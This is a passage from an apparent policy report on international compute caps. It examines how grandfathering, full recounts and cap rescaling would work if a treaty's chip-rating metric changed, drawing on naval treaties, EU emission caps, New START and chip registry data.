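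The shipowner's right to switch voluntarily would be risky in a compute treaty, because owners would switch only the chips whose ratings fall under the new metric. Suppose a country has a million TPU v6es and a million H20s, and the treaty's metric changes from 8-bit operations to memory bandwidth. The country's total is 1.08 million H100-equivalents under the old ratings and 1.68 million under the new ones. If it could pick the lower rating for each type of chip, its total would be 0.64 million. Members could prevent this by making each country choose one set of ratings for all its installed chips.

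### What countries A and B would keep

In the earlier example of two countries near their caps, A was 0.2 million units over its cap after a full recount, and B was 0.5 million over. With grandfathering, both stay legal and keep the headroom they had before. But new chips count at the new ratings (3.0 for A's newer type and 0.8 for B's domestic type), so the same headroom allows fewer of them.

| | Country A | Country B |
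|---|---|---|
| Cap | 11.0m | 4.5m |
| Total with installed chips at old ratings | 10.0m | 4.0m |
| Headroom | 1.0m | 0.5m |
| Chips the headroom bought at the old rating | 0.40m | 0.83m |
| Chips it buys at the new rating | 0.33m | 0.63m |
| Total at new ratings once the country fills its cap | 12.2m | 5.5m |

B also ends up with fewer chips whenever it replaces old hardware. Retiring 1.0 million domestic chips frees 0.6 million units, which is enough for only 0.75 million identical new ones. If B replaced all 5.0 million, it would have 1.25 million fewer chips.

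Even so, B would much rather have this than a full recount. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) gives three reasons why American regulators often hold existing equipment to looser standards than new equipment. Adding pollution controls to an old plant usually costs more than building them into a new one, it seems unfair to change the rules midway, and existing owners have more political influence than future ones, who don't organise. In the 1960s, for instance, Californian car owners successfully fought a requirement to retrofit their cars.

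The cost argument is weaker for chips, because a new rating doesn't require anyone to install anything. It has little effect on a country well below its cap, and only a country that the new rating puts over its cap has to retire working hardware.

Fairness matters more. B bought its domestic chips when each counted for 0.6, and it might have bought something else if it had known about the 0.8. But this claim weakens with time, at least for commercial owners. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so the owner recovered the price in about a year and a half. Those years were unusually good. At the $12,000 a year that Zeoli assumes for later in the chip's life, recovering $40,000 would take more than three years.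 Either way, the owner recovers its money well before the chip wears out. A government that built up its own chip industry for security reasons may see this differently.

The best reason for grandfathering is probably political. If B has a veto, as the United States and China would under the MIRI draft, it can block a metric that puts it over its cap. The old metric would then apply even to new chips. Members who want a better metric may have to accept that it applies only to new chips at first.

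### Identical chips with different ratings

The last row of the table shows the main argument against grandfathering. Once A and B have filled their caps, they hold 11% and 22% more computing power than the caps allow, by the metric members now consider correct. If members changed the metric because the old one missed something dangerous, grandfathering would leave much of it unlimited.

Two identical chips would also count differently if their owner installed one just before the metric changed and the other just after. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 similarly treated cruisers differently depending on when their builders laid them down. A cruiser became "over-age" 16 years after completion if it was laid down before 1 January 1920, and after 20 years if it was laid down later, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. An inspector can look up when a shipyard started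 a cruiser, but would depend on the owner's records to learn when each of millions of identical-looking chips was installed.

Countries would also hurry to install under-rated chips before the cut-off. B could install 0.83 million domestic chips within its headroom before that date but only 0.63 million afterwards, so acting early would gain it about 208,000 chips. It could gain more by retiring its 1.0 million imported chips, which count for 1.0 each under both metrics, and installing 1.67 million domestic ones in their place. Under the new metric these would count for 1.33 million units, a third more than the chips they replaced. Members can discourage this by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed when they announce the revision.

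"Installed" needs a definition too. A chip could be running, in a crate or on order at the cut-off, and owners would argue for whichever definition covered the most chips.

### How the 1922 treaty listed its battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty applied its "standard displacement" only to ships completed after the treaty. Ships already completed kept their tonnage under their own country's system of measurement, according to the official British text, HMSO's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924).

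The treaty also named every battleship and battlecruiser each country could keep: 18 American ships, 22 British, and ten each for France, Italy and Japan. Some of these fleets were larger than the long-term limits, which applied to replacements. The French ships on the list came to 221,170 metric tons, 24% more than the 177,800 tons France could eventually replace them with. France could come down to its limit as the ships aged, rather than scrapping the excess immediately.

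A list of names leaves less room for argument than a definition does, but countries still argued over which ships to list. The original American proposal let the United States, Britain and Japan each keep one battleship of the newest kind, designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Naval Gazing (2018) recounts how the Japanese delegation objected that its second such ship, the *Mutsu*, had entered service a few weeks earlier, and that schoolchildren had donated much of the money for it. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in return the United States could complete two more ships and Britain could build two. The three countries ended up with eight of the newest battleships instead of three. A government that had just opened a flagship data centre would presumably fight as hard to keep it.

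Owners could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship they kept, but with a few exceptions they couldn't change the side armour or main guns. Without such a limit, a ship could have become much stronger while keeping its old rating. The US Navy later stretched the 3,000-ton allowance to justify two aircraft carriers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, that displaced about 36,000 tons each against a limit of 33,000. A compute treaty that let owners add memory or faster links to grandfathered chips would invite similar claims.

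Aircraft carriers were so new in 1921 that the negotiators treated all those in existence or under construction on 12 November, the day the conference opened, as "experimental". These carriers counted towards each country's total, but their owners could replace them at any age, while most other ships had to be 20 years old first. This worked because navies wanted better carriers. But B doesn't want to replace its grandfathered chips, because each replacement uses up more of its cap.

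The treaty's tables also gave a year for scrapping each American, British and Japanese ship on the list, so the last of the old ratings would have disappeared by 1942. After Japan gave notice of withdrawal, the treaty ended in 1936, when 22 of those 50 ships were not yet due for scrapping.

### What happened to exempt coal boilers

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, shows what can happen when an exemption has no end date. Since 1977 a programme called New Source Review has required large new coal boilers to meet strict limits on sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber to clean the exhaust gas. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners modified them substantially.

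Lawmakers expected the exempt boilers to close after about 30 years of operation. But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to the working paper *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

Some of them might have lasted that long anyway. To isolate the effect of the exemption, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences in the boilers and in state rules. The published version found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, 72 out of 100 exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 without the exemption. The exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 hours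 (48 days) more each year.

Stavins explains the mechanism with a simple model. In a competitive market, an owner keeps a machine until the age T at which

C(T) = NR

where C(T) is the cost of maintaining a machine of that age and NR is the revenue it brings in, net of other costs. Maintenance costs rise as the machine gets older. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, firms buy fewer of them, the revenue from each existing machine goes up, and owners keep the old ones longer. When old machines pollute more than new ones, a stricter rule for new machines can even increase total pollution for a while.

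A compute cap would have the first of these effects even without grandfathering, because it makes computing power scarce and raises what an old chip can earn. Grandfathering adds a penalty for replacing the chip. In B's case, an identical replacement uses a third more of the cap.

The exemption for boilers also ended if owners made major changes, which gave them a reason to avoid modernising. An exemption that lasted until an owner upgraded a chip would likewise discourage upgrades, although members of a compute treaty might welcome that.

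Stavins expects the worst results for equipment that wears out and becomes outdated slowly, such as power plants and buildings. AI chips become outdated much faster, so the effect should normally be smaller. How much smaller depends on how long owners keep the chips.

### How long do AI chips last?

Investors have been arguing for more than a year about how long AI chips keep their value. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, claimed in 2025 that big technology companies were spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) also doubted that demand for old chips was strong, because H100 rental prices had fallen from over $8 an hour to around $2.50.

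Prices have since recovered from their low, and most of the newer evidence suggests that chips last a long time. According to Zeoli, one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Google's cloud business retired Nvidia's P100 nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, though the chips still worked. The operators of an American research cluster physically replaced only 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. Zeoli traces the popular claim that busy chips last one to three years to a single post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect.

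The cloud company CoreWeave has a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. An A100 bought two years after launch would have served only seven years by then.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, cautions that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, because a new one does the same work more cheaply. For now, though, owners have good reason to keep old chips. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run and rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, so the owner should keep it under the rule in Stavins's model. Rajgopal also points out that new chips may need new buildings, power supplies and cooling, so swapping them in is rarely simple.

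Five years is therefore a fairly short estimate of how long a chip stays in use, and eight is plausible.

### How fast the old ratings fade

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. This growth rate allows a simple estimate of how quickly old ratings would lose importance without a cap.

If the capacity added each year is 2.5 times the previous year's, and the year before the revision added 1 unit, then earlier years added 0.4, 0.16 and so on, for a total stock of about 1.67 units. The next year adds 2.5 units. If no chips retire, the stock is then 4.17 units, and chips with old ratings make up 1.67 / 4.17 = 40% of it. The year after adds 6.25 units, and their share falls to 16%. In general, the share after n years is 1 / 2.5ⁿ.

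Under a binding cap the stock can't grow, so the old chips' share falls only as they retire and are replaced. If they retire evenly over five years, a fifth go each year.

| Years after the revision | No cap, additions grow 2.5-fold a year | Binding cap, five-year retirement | Binding cap, eight-year retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 88% |
| 2 | 16% | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 6% | 40% | 63% |
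| 4 | 3% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 0% | 38% |

Grandfathering therefore lasts longest in countries where the caps have the most effect. A country with room to grow under its cap soon has an almost correct total, but it was in no danger of exceeding the cap anyway.

Even the slower columns may be optimistic at first, because they are based on a fleet with equal numbers of chips of every age. A country that reaches its cap after years of rapid growth has mostly young chips. If its annual additions had grown 2.5-fold a year, 84% of its capacity would be less than two years old. With a service life of eight years, less than 1% of the old capacity would retire in the first two years.

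The old ratings initially leave out 1.0 million units from the total for B's domestic chips. If the chips retire at an even rate, 0.6 million of those units would remain after two years with a five-year chip life, or 0.75 million with an eight-year life. If B had filled its cap and the exemption ended then, B would immediately exceed its cap by that amount. To avoid this, B would need to have left room in advance, or members would need to adjust its cap.

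## If every chip is recounted, what should happen to the caps?

A full recount gives every installed chip its new rating on a set date, so each country's total is correct under the new metric from then on. But the caps are still in the old units. Members can leave them unchanged, multiply them all by one common factor, or multiply each cap by the ratio of that country's new total to its old total. When these ratios differ between countries, no rule can keep both the agreed balance between the caps and the room each country had to grow.

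### Three rules for countries A and B

If the caps stay fixed, both countries from the earlier example exceed them on the day of the recount. A must cut 0.2 million units, which it could do by retiring 5% of its older chips. B must cut 0.5 million units, which equals 625,000 of its 5 million domestic chips.

This result depends partly on the reference chip. If members kept A's newer chips at 2.5, rather than its older ones at 1.0, every new rating would be a sixth lower. A's total would be 9.3 million and B's would be 4.2 million, both under their old caps.

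Scaling both caps by the same factor removes this problem. The two countries' combined stock rises from 14.0 million to 16.2 million units, a ratio of 1.157. Multiplying both caps by 1.157 gives 12.73 million for A and 5.21 million for B, and both comply. But A's headroom grows from 1.0 million to 1.53 million units, while B's shrinks from 0.5 million to 0.21 million. B could have bought 830,000 more domestic chips before the revision and can now buy only about 260,000.

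B was also a little lucky, because if it had started with 4.3 million units of the same mix of chips, it would have been about 0.16 million over its new cap.

The last option is to multiply A's cap by A's ratio of 1.12 and B's cap by B's ratio of 1.25. The caps become 12.32 million and 5.63 million, and each country keeps the same headroom as a percentage of its stock. But B's cap rises from 41% to 46% of A's, which A never agreed to.

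| | Before the revision | Fixed caps | Common factor | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's cap | 11.0m | 11.0m | 12.73m | 12.32m |
| A's headroom | 1.0m | −0.2m | 1.53m | 1.12m |
| A's headroom as a share of its stock | 10% | −2% | 14% | 10% |
| B's cap | 4.5m | 4.5m | 5.21m | 5.63m |
| B's headroom | 0.5m | −0.5m | 0.21m | 0.63m |
| B's headroom as a share of its stock | 12.5% | −10% | 4% | 12.5% |
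| B's cap as a share of A's | 41% | 41% | 41% | 46% |

### Why no rule can keep both promises

The conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. Let C be a country's old cap, S its old rated stock and R its re-rating ratio, and let k be the factor by which the members multiply its cap. After the recount, its cap is kC and its stock is RS.

To preserve the ratio between the two caps, members need

k_A C_A / (k_B C_B) = C_A / C_B, which means k_A = k_B.

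To preserve a country's headroom as a share of its stock, they need

(kC − RS) / RS = (C − S) / S, so kC / RS = C / S, and therefore k = R.

If both conditions hold for both countries, then R_A = k_A = k_B = R_B. So when the re-rating ratios differ, no new caps can satisfy both conditions for both countries. The same argument holds for any number of countries, and also holds if members measure headroom as a share of the cap instead.

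Members could still compromise by setting caps halfway between the common-factor and own-ratio figures, at 12.52 million for A and 5.42 million for B. B's headroom would then be 8% of its stock and its cap would be 43% of A's, so each side would lose something.

They could also raise each country's cap by the number of units that the revision added to that country's total. The caps would then be 12.2 million and 5.5 million, the same totals that A and B would reach if they filled their caps under lifelong grandfathering. Each country would keep the same headroom in units, but the ratio between the caps would change, and the headroom would be a smaller share of each country's stock.

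How to rescale the caps depends on how the members set them. If they started from each country's existing stock and added room for growth, scaling each cap by that country's own ratio of new to old ratings is closer to what they agreed. If they meant the caps to maintain a balance of power, such as equal ceilings for two rivals, scaling every cap by the same factor is closer.

A also has a practical objection to the own-ratio rule. B's cap rises because the old metric underrated its domestic chips, but B can use the extra units for any chips it likes. Its old cap would have held 4.5 million imported chips, and the new one would hold 5.6 million of the same chips, a quarter more, even though their rating hasn't changed.

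### Why governments would argue about the metric

Published specifications make it easy for a government to work out its re-rating ratio under each proposed metric, which gives it a reason to prefer some metrics to others. If the caps stay fixed, each country wants a metric that lowers its own total, but if all caps are multiplied by a common factor, it wants one that raises its total by less than everyone else's.

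Suppose again that the United States owns only Nvidia B300s and China owns only the mix of Ascends that Huawei is making in 2026, and that China's total is 14% of America's by 8-bit operations. Switching to memory bandwidth multiplies the American total by 1.05 and the Chinese total by 1.32, but it multiplies the combined total by only 1.08 because the American stock is much larger. If both caps were multiplied by 1.08, China would exceed its new cap unless it had been at least 18% below the old one.

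Switching to TPP would do the reverse. The American total would rise by half and the Chinese total wouldn't change, so the common factor would be 1.44. Both caps would rise by 44%, which would give China room for more chips but put the United States over its cap unless it had been at least about 4% below it before the switch.

China should strongly prefer TPP to memory bandwidth under a common factor, but it might well prefer memory bandwidth under the own-ratio rule. Under that rule, neither metric would change its proportional headroom, but memory bandwidth would raise its cap by 32%, and China could use its headroom to buy chips whose ratings had risen by less than that. If it planned to buy only Ascend 950DTs, whose rating more than doubles, it could buy fewer of them after the switch. A government's preferred metric would therefore depend on both the rescaling rule and the chips it plans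 to buy.

Engineers would find it hard to settle this on technical grounds, because someone who argues that memory matters more than arithmetic for AI agents may be right but may also work for the government that would gain from the change.

### Does a rule agreed in advance help?

Members could write the rule for rescaling the caps into the treaty before anyone knows what the next metric will be. The European Union has done something similar with its national emission caps.

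From 2013 to 2020, EU law capped each member state's emissions outside the carbon market, mainly from transport, buildings and farming. The EU knew that the warming factors for methane and other gases would change, so the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 March 2013* contained two complete tables of caps, one calculated with the old factors and one with the new. The second table would apply from the first year countries had to report with the new factors.

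The Commission calculated both tables with the same formula from each country's past emissions, so the result resembles the own-ratio rule. Germany's cap for 2013 rose by 1.8% from the old table to the new one, from 487.1 million tonnes to 495.7 million. Ireland's rose by 4.6%, from 45.2 million to 47.2 million, presumably because its many cattle emit a lot of methane. The increases ranged from 0.8% for Luxembourg to 6.6% for Cyprus, so the ratios between national caps changed.

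The EU also prepared for changes in the methods for estimating emissions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 525/2013* (2013) required the Commission to check by December 2016 whether new methods changed any country's relevant total by more than 1%, and allowed it to revise the caps if they did. The Commission found a difference of more than 1% for most countries and proposed new caps for all of them, according to the draft in the Council of the EU's *Commission Decision of XXX amending Decision 2013/162/EU* (2017).

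Some of these changes were large. The revision set Britain's cap for 2017 at 360.6 million tonnes, 6% higher than the figure of about 340.9 million if the earlier straight-line path had continued. Cyprus's cap fell by 29%, from about 5.9 million tonnes to 4.2 million. Even so, according to a note from the Council of the EU, the member states' environment working party examined the draft through an informal written procedure and agreed that there were no grounds to oppose it.

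This is good evidence that an advance rule can work, but the EU had advantages that a compute treaty would lack. The member states could block the revision only by a qualified majority and only on limited legal grounds, for example that the Commission had exceeded its powers. Cyprus couldn't veto it just because its cap had fallen, whereas the United States and China would have a veto under the MIRI draft.

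The EU's member states also took their warming factors and methods from the UN climate process, which their own negotiators hadn't designed for this purpose. In a compute treaty, the same governments would choose the metric and be bound by the resulting caps. A rescaling rule agreed in advance would settle what happens to the caps, but each government would still calculate how every proposed metric would affect it and vote accordingly.

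The stakes in choosing a metric would be lower under the own-ratio rule, because no new metric could push a country over its cap. Negotiators would mostly argue about future purchases and the ratio between the caps. With a common factor or fixed caps, a vote to change the metric could force a country to switch off working chips.

An own-ratio rule needs a reference stock that countries can't alter once they know the new ratings. If B heard about the revision early, it could swap its imported chips for domestic ones, as it might before a grandfathering cut-off. Its old total would still be 4.0 million units, but its ratio would rise from 1.25 to 1.33 and its new cap from 5.6 million to 6.0 million. The 2013 decision avoided this by using emissions from 2005 and from 2008 to 2010, which governments could no longer change.

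*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/2126* (2020) calculated the EU's caps for 2021 to 2030 with the same warming factors that countries use in their emissions reports, so the caps and the totals stay consistent. But under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/895* (2026), the path of caps for 2026 to 2030 starts from each country's average emissions in 2021 to 2023, as the law had specified in advance, so a country that emitted more in those years starts from a higher cap. A compute treaty with a similar formula would encourage countries to buy chips just before the reference date.

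### Is a full recount retroactive?

B's government would probably call the recount retroactive, since it bought its domestic chips when each counted for 0.6. The word has a narrower meaning in law. Under Article 28 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless the parties intend otherwise, a treaty doesn't bind a country in relation to acts or facts that took place, or situations that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that country. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

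The article deals with new treaties, but the same reasoning applies to a revised table of ratings. Suppose the new ratings take effect on 1 January 2030. B's purchase of the chips in 2027 is a past act, and its total of 4.0 million units in December 2029 is a past fact. But its possession of the chips continues into 2030, so counting them at 0.8 from January applies the current rule to the current stock.

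B's compliance in 2029 should be judged by the ratings in force that year. Declaring B over its cap throughout 2029 because its chips came to 5.0 million units under later ratings would be retroactive. B's old reports stay correct, and so does any finding that it complied. The 2029 ratings should also apply if inspectors discover in 2031 that B hid 600,000 imported chips in 2029. B's true total under those ratings would be 4.6 million units, which breached its 4.5 million cap, and a later increase in the cap wouldn't excuse the breach.

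The line is less clear if the treaty limits a country's average stock over a year and the ratings change in July. Applying the new ratings from January would recount B's stock for months it can no longer change. Members could avoid the problem by starting new ratings only at the beginning of a reporting period.

In 2017, the EU similarly revised the caps for 2017 to 2020 but left those for 2013 to 2016 alone, because governments could no longer change their policies for years that had passed.

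These points don't make a recount fair to B, but Article 28 gives B no right to keep the old ratings. B would have to negotiate that right into the treaty.

### How New START recounted existing warheads

The United States and Russia carried out something close to a full recount when they replaced the 1991 START treaty (START I), which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains that under START I, each side counted the other's missiles and bombers, rather than actual warheads, and multiplied them by the number of warheads attributed to each type. These attributed numbers worked much like chip ratings. A missile usually counted for the most warheads its type had carried in tests, however many it actually carried.

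Bombers had more generous ratings. The *START Treaty*, as published by the US State Department, counted each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. The American bombers could carry up to 20 of these missiles and the Soviet ones up to 16. A nuclear bomber without these missiles counted as one warhead, although it might carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

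The *New START Treaty*, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, changed how weapons already in service were counted. Each missile now counted as the number of warheads actually on it, and each nuclear bomber counted as one warhead.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed missile | warheads attributed to its type | warheads actually on it |
| A bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | usually 10 (US) or 8 (Soviet) | 1 |
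| Any other nuclear bomber | 1 | 1 |
| Limit on warheads, per side | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Limit on deployed missiles and bombers, per side | 1,600 | 700 |
| American warheads counted | 5,576 (January 2009) | 1,800 (February 2011) |
| Russian warheads counted | 3,909 (January 2009) | 1,537 (February 2011) |

According to the Arms Control Association, the US Navy had begun to load different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type, so the old rule would have counted too many. The new bomber rule is harder to defend as a measurement. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none, and the negotiators picked an arbitrary number. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (2010) called it a "fake" counting rule. He noted that a bomber can carry between six and 20 weapons, and that each side could use the room this left under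 the limit to deploy more warheads on fast ballistic missiles.

The change in counting rules greatly reduced the totals. *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists 616 Russian warheads attributed to bombers under START I, eight for each of 77 aircraft. Under New START, 77 bombers count as 77 warheads. START I also counted 100 American silos that no longer held missiles as if each were loaded.

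If we treat the forces as unchanged between the two counts, the re-rating ratio was 0.32 for the United States and 0.39 for Russia. These ratios are approximate because both countries' forces actually changed somewhat in those two years.

Under the old limit of 6,000 warheads, the new counting rules would have raised American headroom from 424 warheads to 4,200. The negotiators therefore set new limits in the same treaty. The two countries' combined count under the new rules was about 0.35 times their count under the old ones, so scaling the limit by the same factor would have lowered it to roughly 2,110. They chose 1,550, about 27% lower. Most of the apparent cut from 6,000 to 1,550 came from the change in counting, and the rest came from a tighter limit.

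Scaling by each country's own ratio would have given the United States a limit of about 1,940 warheads and Russia about 2,360. It is hard to imagine the US Senate accepting that. The two countries had equal limits under START I and kept them equal, although at the first count Russia was already 13 warheads below the new limit and the United States was 250 above it. Both had seven years to comply with all the new limits, and both met the deadline of 5 February 2018.

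The new rules didn't reopen either country's record under START I, which had expired in December 2009, more than a year before New START took effect.

Governments that negotiate new limits together with new rules can look at the actual totals and choose caps they both accept, which no formula can guarantee. But this works only while they are willing to negotiate. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on these weapons for the first time in decades, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should already have begun, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). Members of a compute treaty could negotiate new caps whenever they revised the metric, but they would be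 wise to agree on a rescaling rule that applies if those talks fail.

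## What records make a recount possible?

To recount a country's chips under a new metric, inspectors need to know how many of each model it holds. A declared total isn't enough, because very different mixes of chips can have the same total under the old metric. The register in the MIRI draft would supply most of the data for a recount, but it has no field for installation dates, which grandfathering depends on. Public data on today's chips is much patchier, and some corrections to it have been as large as the effect of a new metric.

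### Why a total cannot be re-rated

An inspector who knows only a country's total under the old metric can't work out its total under the new one, because the change depends on which chips the country owns. Suppose a country declares 1.0 million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit operations, and treaty members then switch to memory bandwidth. If the country owns only H100s, its total stays at 1.0 million. If it owns only TPU v6es, about 1.08 million of them, its total falls to 0.53 million. If it owns only H20s, about 6.7 million of them, its total rises to about 8 million.

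Once the inspector knows how many chips of each model a country has, the recount is simple. Members could keep a shared table of each model's operations per second at each precision, memory size, memory bandwidth and link speed, use it to calculate the new ratings, and multiply those by each country's counts. Epoch AI already publishes data on more than 180 AI accelerators. Because it also estimates sales by model, it could apply its new inference index to chips that companies had bought before the index existed.

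Most of these attributes are on data sheets, so members could add a missing one later. Link speeds and test results are harder to recover. Link speed depends partly on how the owner has installed the chips, so each site has to report it. Test results depend on the software and servers of the time. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Shanghai company that is developing its own unit of computing power, compared ratings calculated from data sheets with ratings calibrated from measurements. The two differed by about 10% for the H200 and 74% for AMD's MI300X. If members might one day want a metric based on tests, they should test each model while it is still common.

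Records must also give each chip's exact model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* groups H100s and H200s together because Nvidia doesn't report them separately. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold a combined 4 million of these chips outside China by October 2025. They count as 4 million H100-equivalents by 8-bit operations, whatever the mix, but could count as from 4.0 million (if all were H100s) to 5.7 million (if all were H200s) by memory bandwidth.

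The word "chip" can also be ambiguous. Huang also gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia's next generation, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. By the usual definition, there were 3 million. A country that counted the pieces but used the rating for the whole package would report twice its actual total.

### Would the MIRI draft's register be enough?

Scher and colleagues would require each country to submit a register of its covered chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and to update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their interconnects, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available".

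The draft has no field for memory, but a recount based on memory could still work if inspectors can identify the chips. If a data centre lists 10,000 H200s, an inspector can look up the H200's memory bandwidth and rate them at about 14,300 H100-equivalents. But the draft doesn't define "type", and an entry like "A100" would be too vague, because Nvidia sold A100s with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory and the larger version reads its memory about 30% faster. Members could treat a vague entry like an unlisted version and give it the highest rating in its family. The interconnect field would help with a metric that counts links.

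A bigger problem is that the register leaves out sets of chips too small to be covered clusters. This suits the draft, which limits clusters, but a national cap would need to count every chip. The drafters don't expect many loose chips to remain once countries have registered their clusters. They ask countries to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but don't require them to register each sale. Because the draft measures H100-equivalents by TPP, a sale of six H20s would fall below that level, even though the six chips would count as about seven H100s by memory bandwidth.

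Owners also have to keep broken and surplus chips in their records until the technical body certifies their destruction. This makes it harder to pass off working chips as scrap, but a full recount would also apply the new rating to broken chips still on record. A country near its cap would therefore want their destruction certified quickly.

Grandfathering is harder to support. Suppose chips installed before 1 January keep their old rating, and a country files its register on 1 December and again on 1 March. A chip that first appears in the March register could have been installed before or after the cut-off. The draft provides for inspectors to track newly made chips from the factory to installation, so the inspectors' records could supply the date. Members could also exempt only the chips listed in the last register filed before they announced the revision.

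Grandfathering needs serial numbers. Without them, an owner could replace an old chip with a new one of the same model, and the quantity in the register would stay the same. If the register lacks a chip's memory size, an inspector can check the chip, whereas a company restating its base-year emissions may have lost the old fuel records it needs. But an inspector can't tell from the chip when its owner installed it. If a chip has no usable serial number, inspectors could attach a tag, much as the CFE Treaty required a permanent number on converted helicopters.

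Most other proposals would at least start such a record. Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight they surveyed include a registry of chip locations. Compiling the first registry would take a lot of work, because Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips.

### How many chips does China have?

Without a register, outsiders can still make a rough estimate of a country's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. At the time, Epoch AI put the world total at about 20 million.

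| Source of the computing power | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.46m | 0.40m–0.57m |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45m | 0.19m–1.35m |
| Chips made in China | 0.90m | 0.56m–1.10m |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03m | 0.60m–1.80m |
| **Total** | **2.8m** | **1.8m–4.8m** |

Chinese companies rent the largest part in foreign data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia. A cap on the chips in each country would count these chips towards the host country's total and leave China with about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total. This is close to the 10% Epoch AI later estimated from customs and production data. A register should therefore record a chip's location, owner and user in separate fields. Epoch AI has started to track users separately, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers computing power that five leading developers rent or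 use.

China's legal chip purchases would be the easiest part to recount because ChinaTalk lists them by model. They include about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit operations and about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. Changing the metric could therefore matter more for China than most of the uncertainty about how many chips it has.

Nobody could recount the smuggled chips with any confidence. ChinaTalk counts each of the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as one H100-equivalent because it assumes most were H100s or H200s. By memory bandwidth, they could count as up to 200,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips is also very uncertain. The estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of news that Supermicro executives had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

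Some Chinese chips can't be rated under any metric yet. Tsingmicro and Sunrise have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, but ChinaTalk couldn't find the specifications or the exact number shipped.

ChinaTalk published a second estimate the next day under the same title, based on how much computing China's AI services and training runs need. It also came to 2.8 million. The match offers limited reassurance because the second estimate depends heavily on what share of the fleet is working at any moment. It is 5.6 million at 10%, 2.8 million at 20% and 1.9 million at 30%. This method doesn't count chips, so its result can't be re-rated.

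### How large are the corrections?

Even Epoch AI's chip sales data has needed large corrections. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36% in January, but raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%. Google had moved to newer models faster than Epoch had assumed. In March, Epoch cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed sales volumes.

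A third kind of error is double counting. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its data on chip owners reports that Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Serial numbers would expose this error immediately.

The TPU correction was larger than the 32% that switching to memory bandwidth would add to the total for Huawei's 2026 output. Anyone who saw only the TPU totals from before and after January could easily have thought Epoch had changed its metric.

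A treaty would have inspectors and company records, so its errors should be smaller. But the first registers would cover millions of chips that companies bought before they had to keep such records, so some large corrections seem likely.

### What China's official statistics leave out

China has a national system for measuring computing power, but it wouldn't support a recount. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads the system, operators report every quarter, and officials randomly check at least a tenth of machine rooms. The system converts the capacity of ordinary processors, GPUs and other chips to peak 32-bit operations per second and adds up the results in EFLOPS (a billion billion operations per second). A definition published by the Beijing Municipal Government also uses 32-bit operations.

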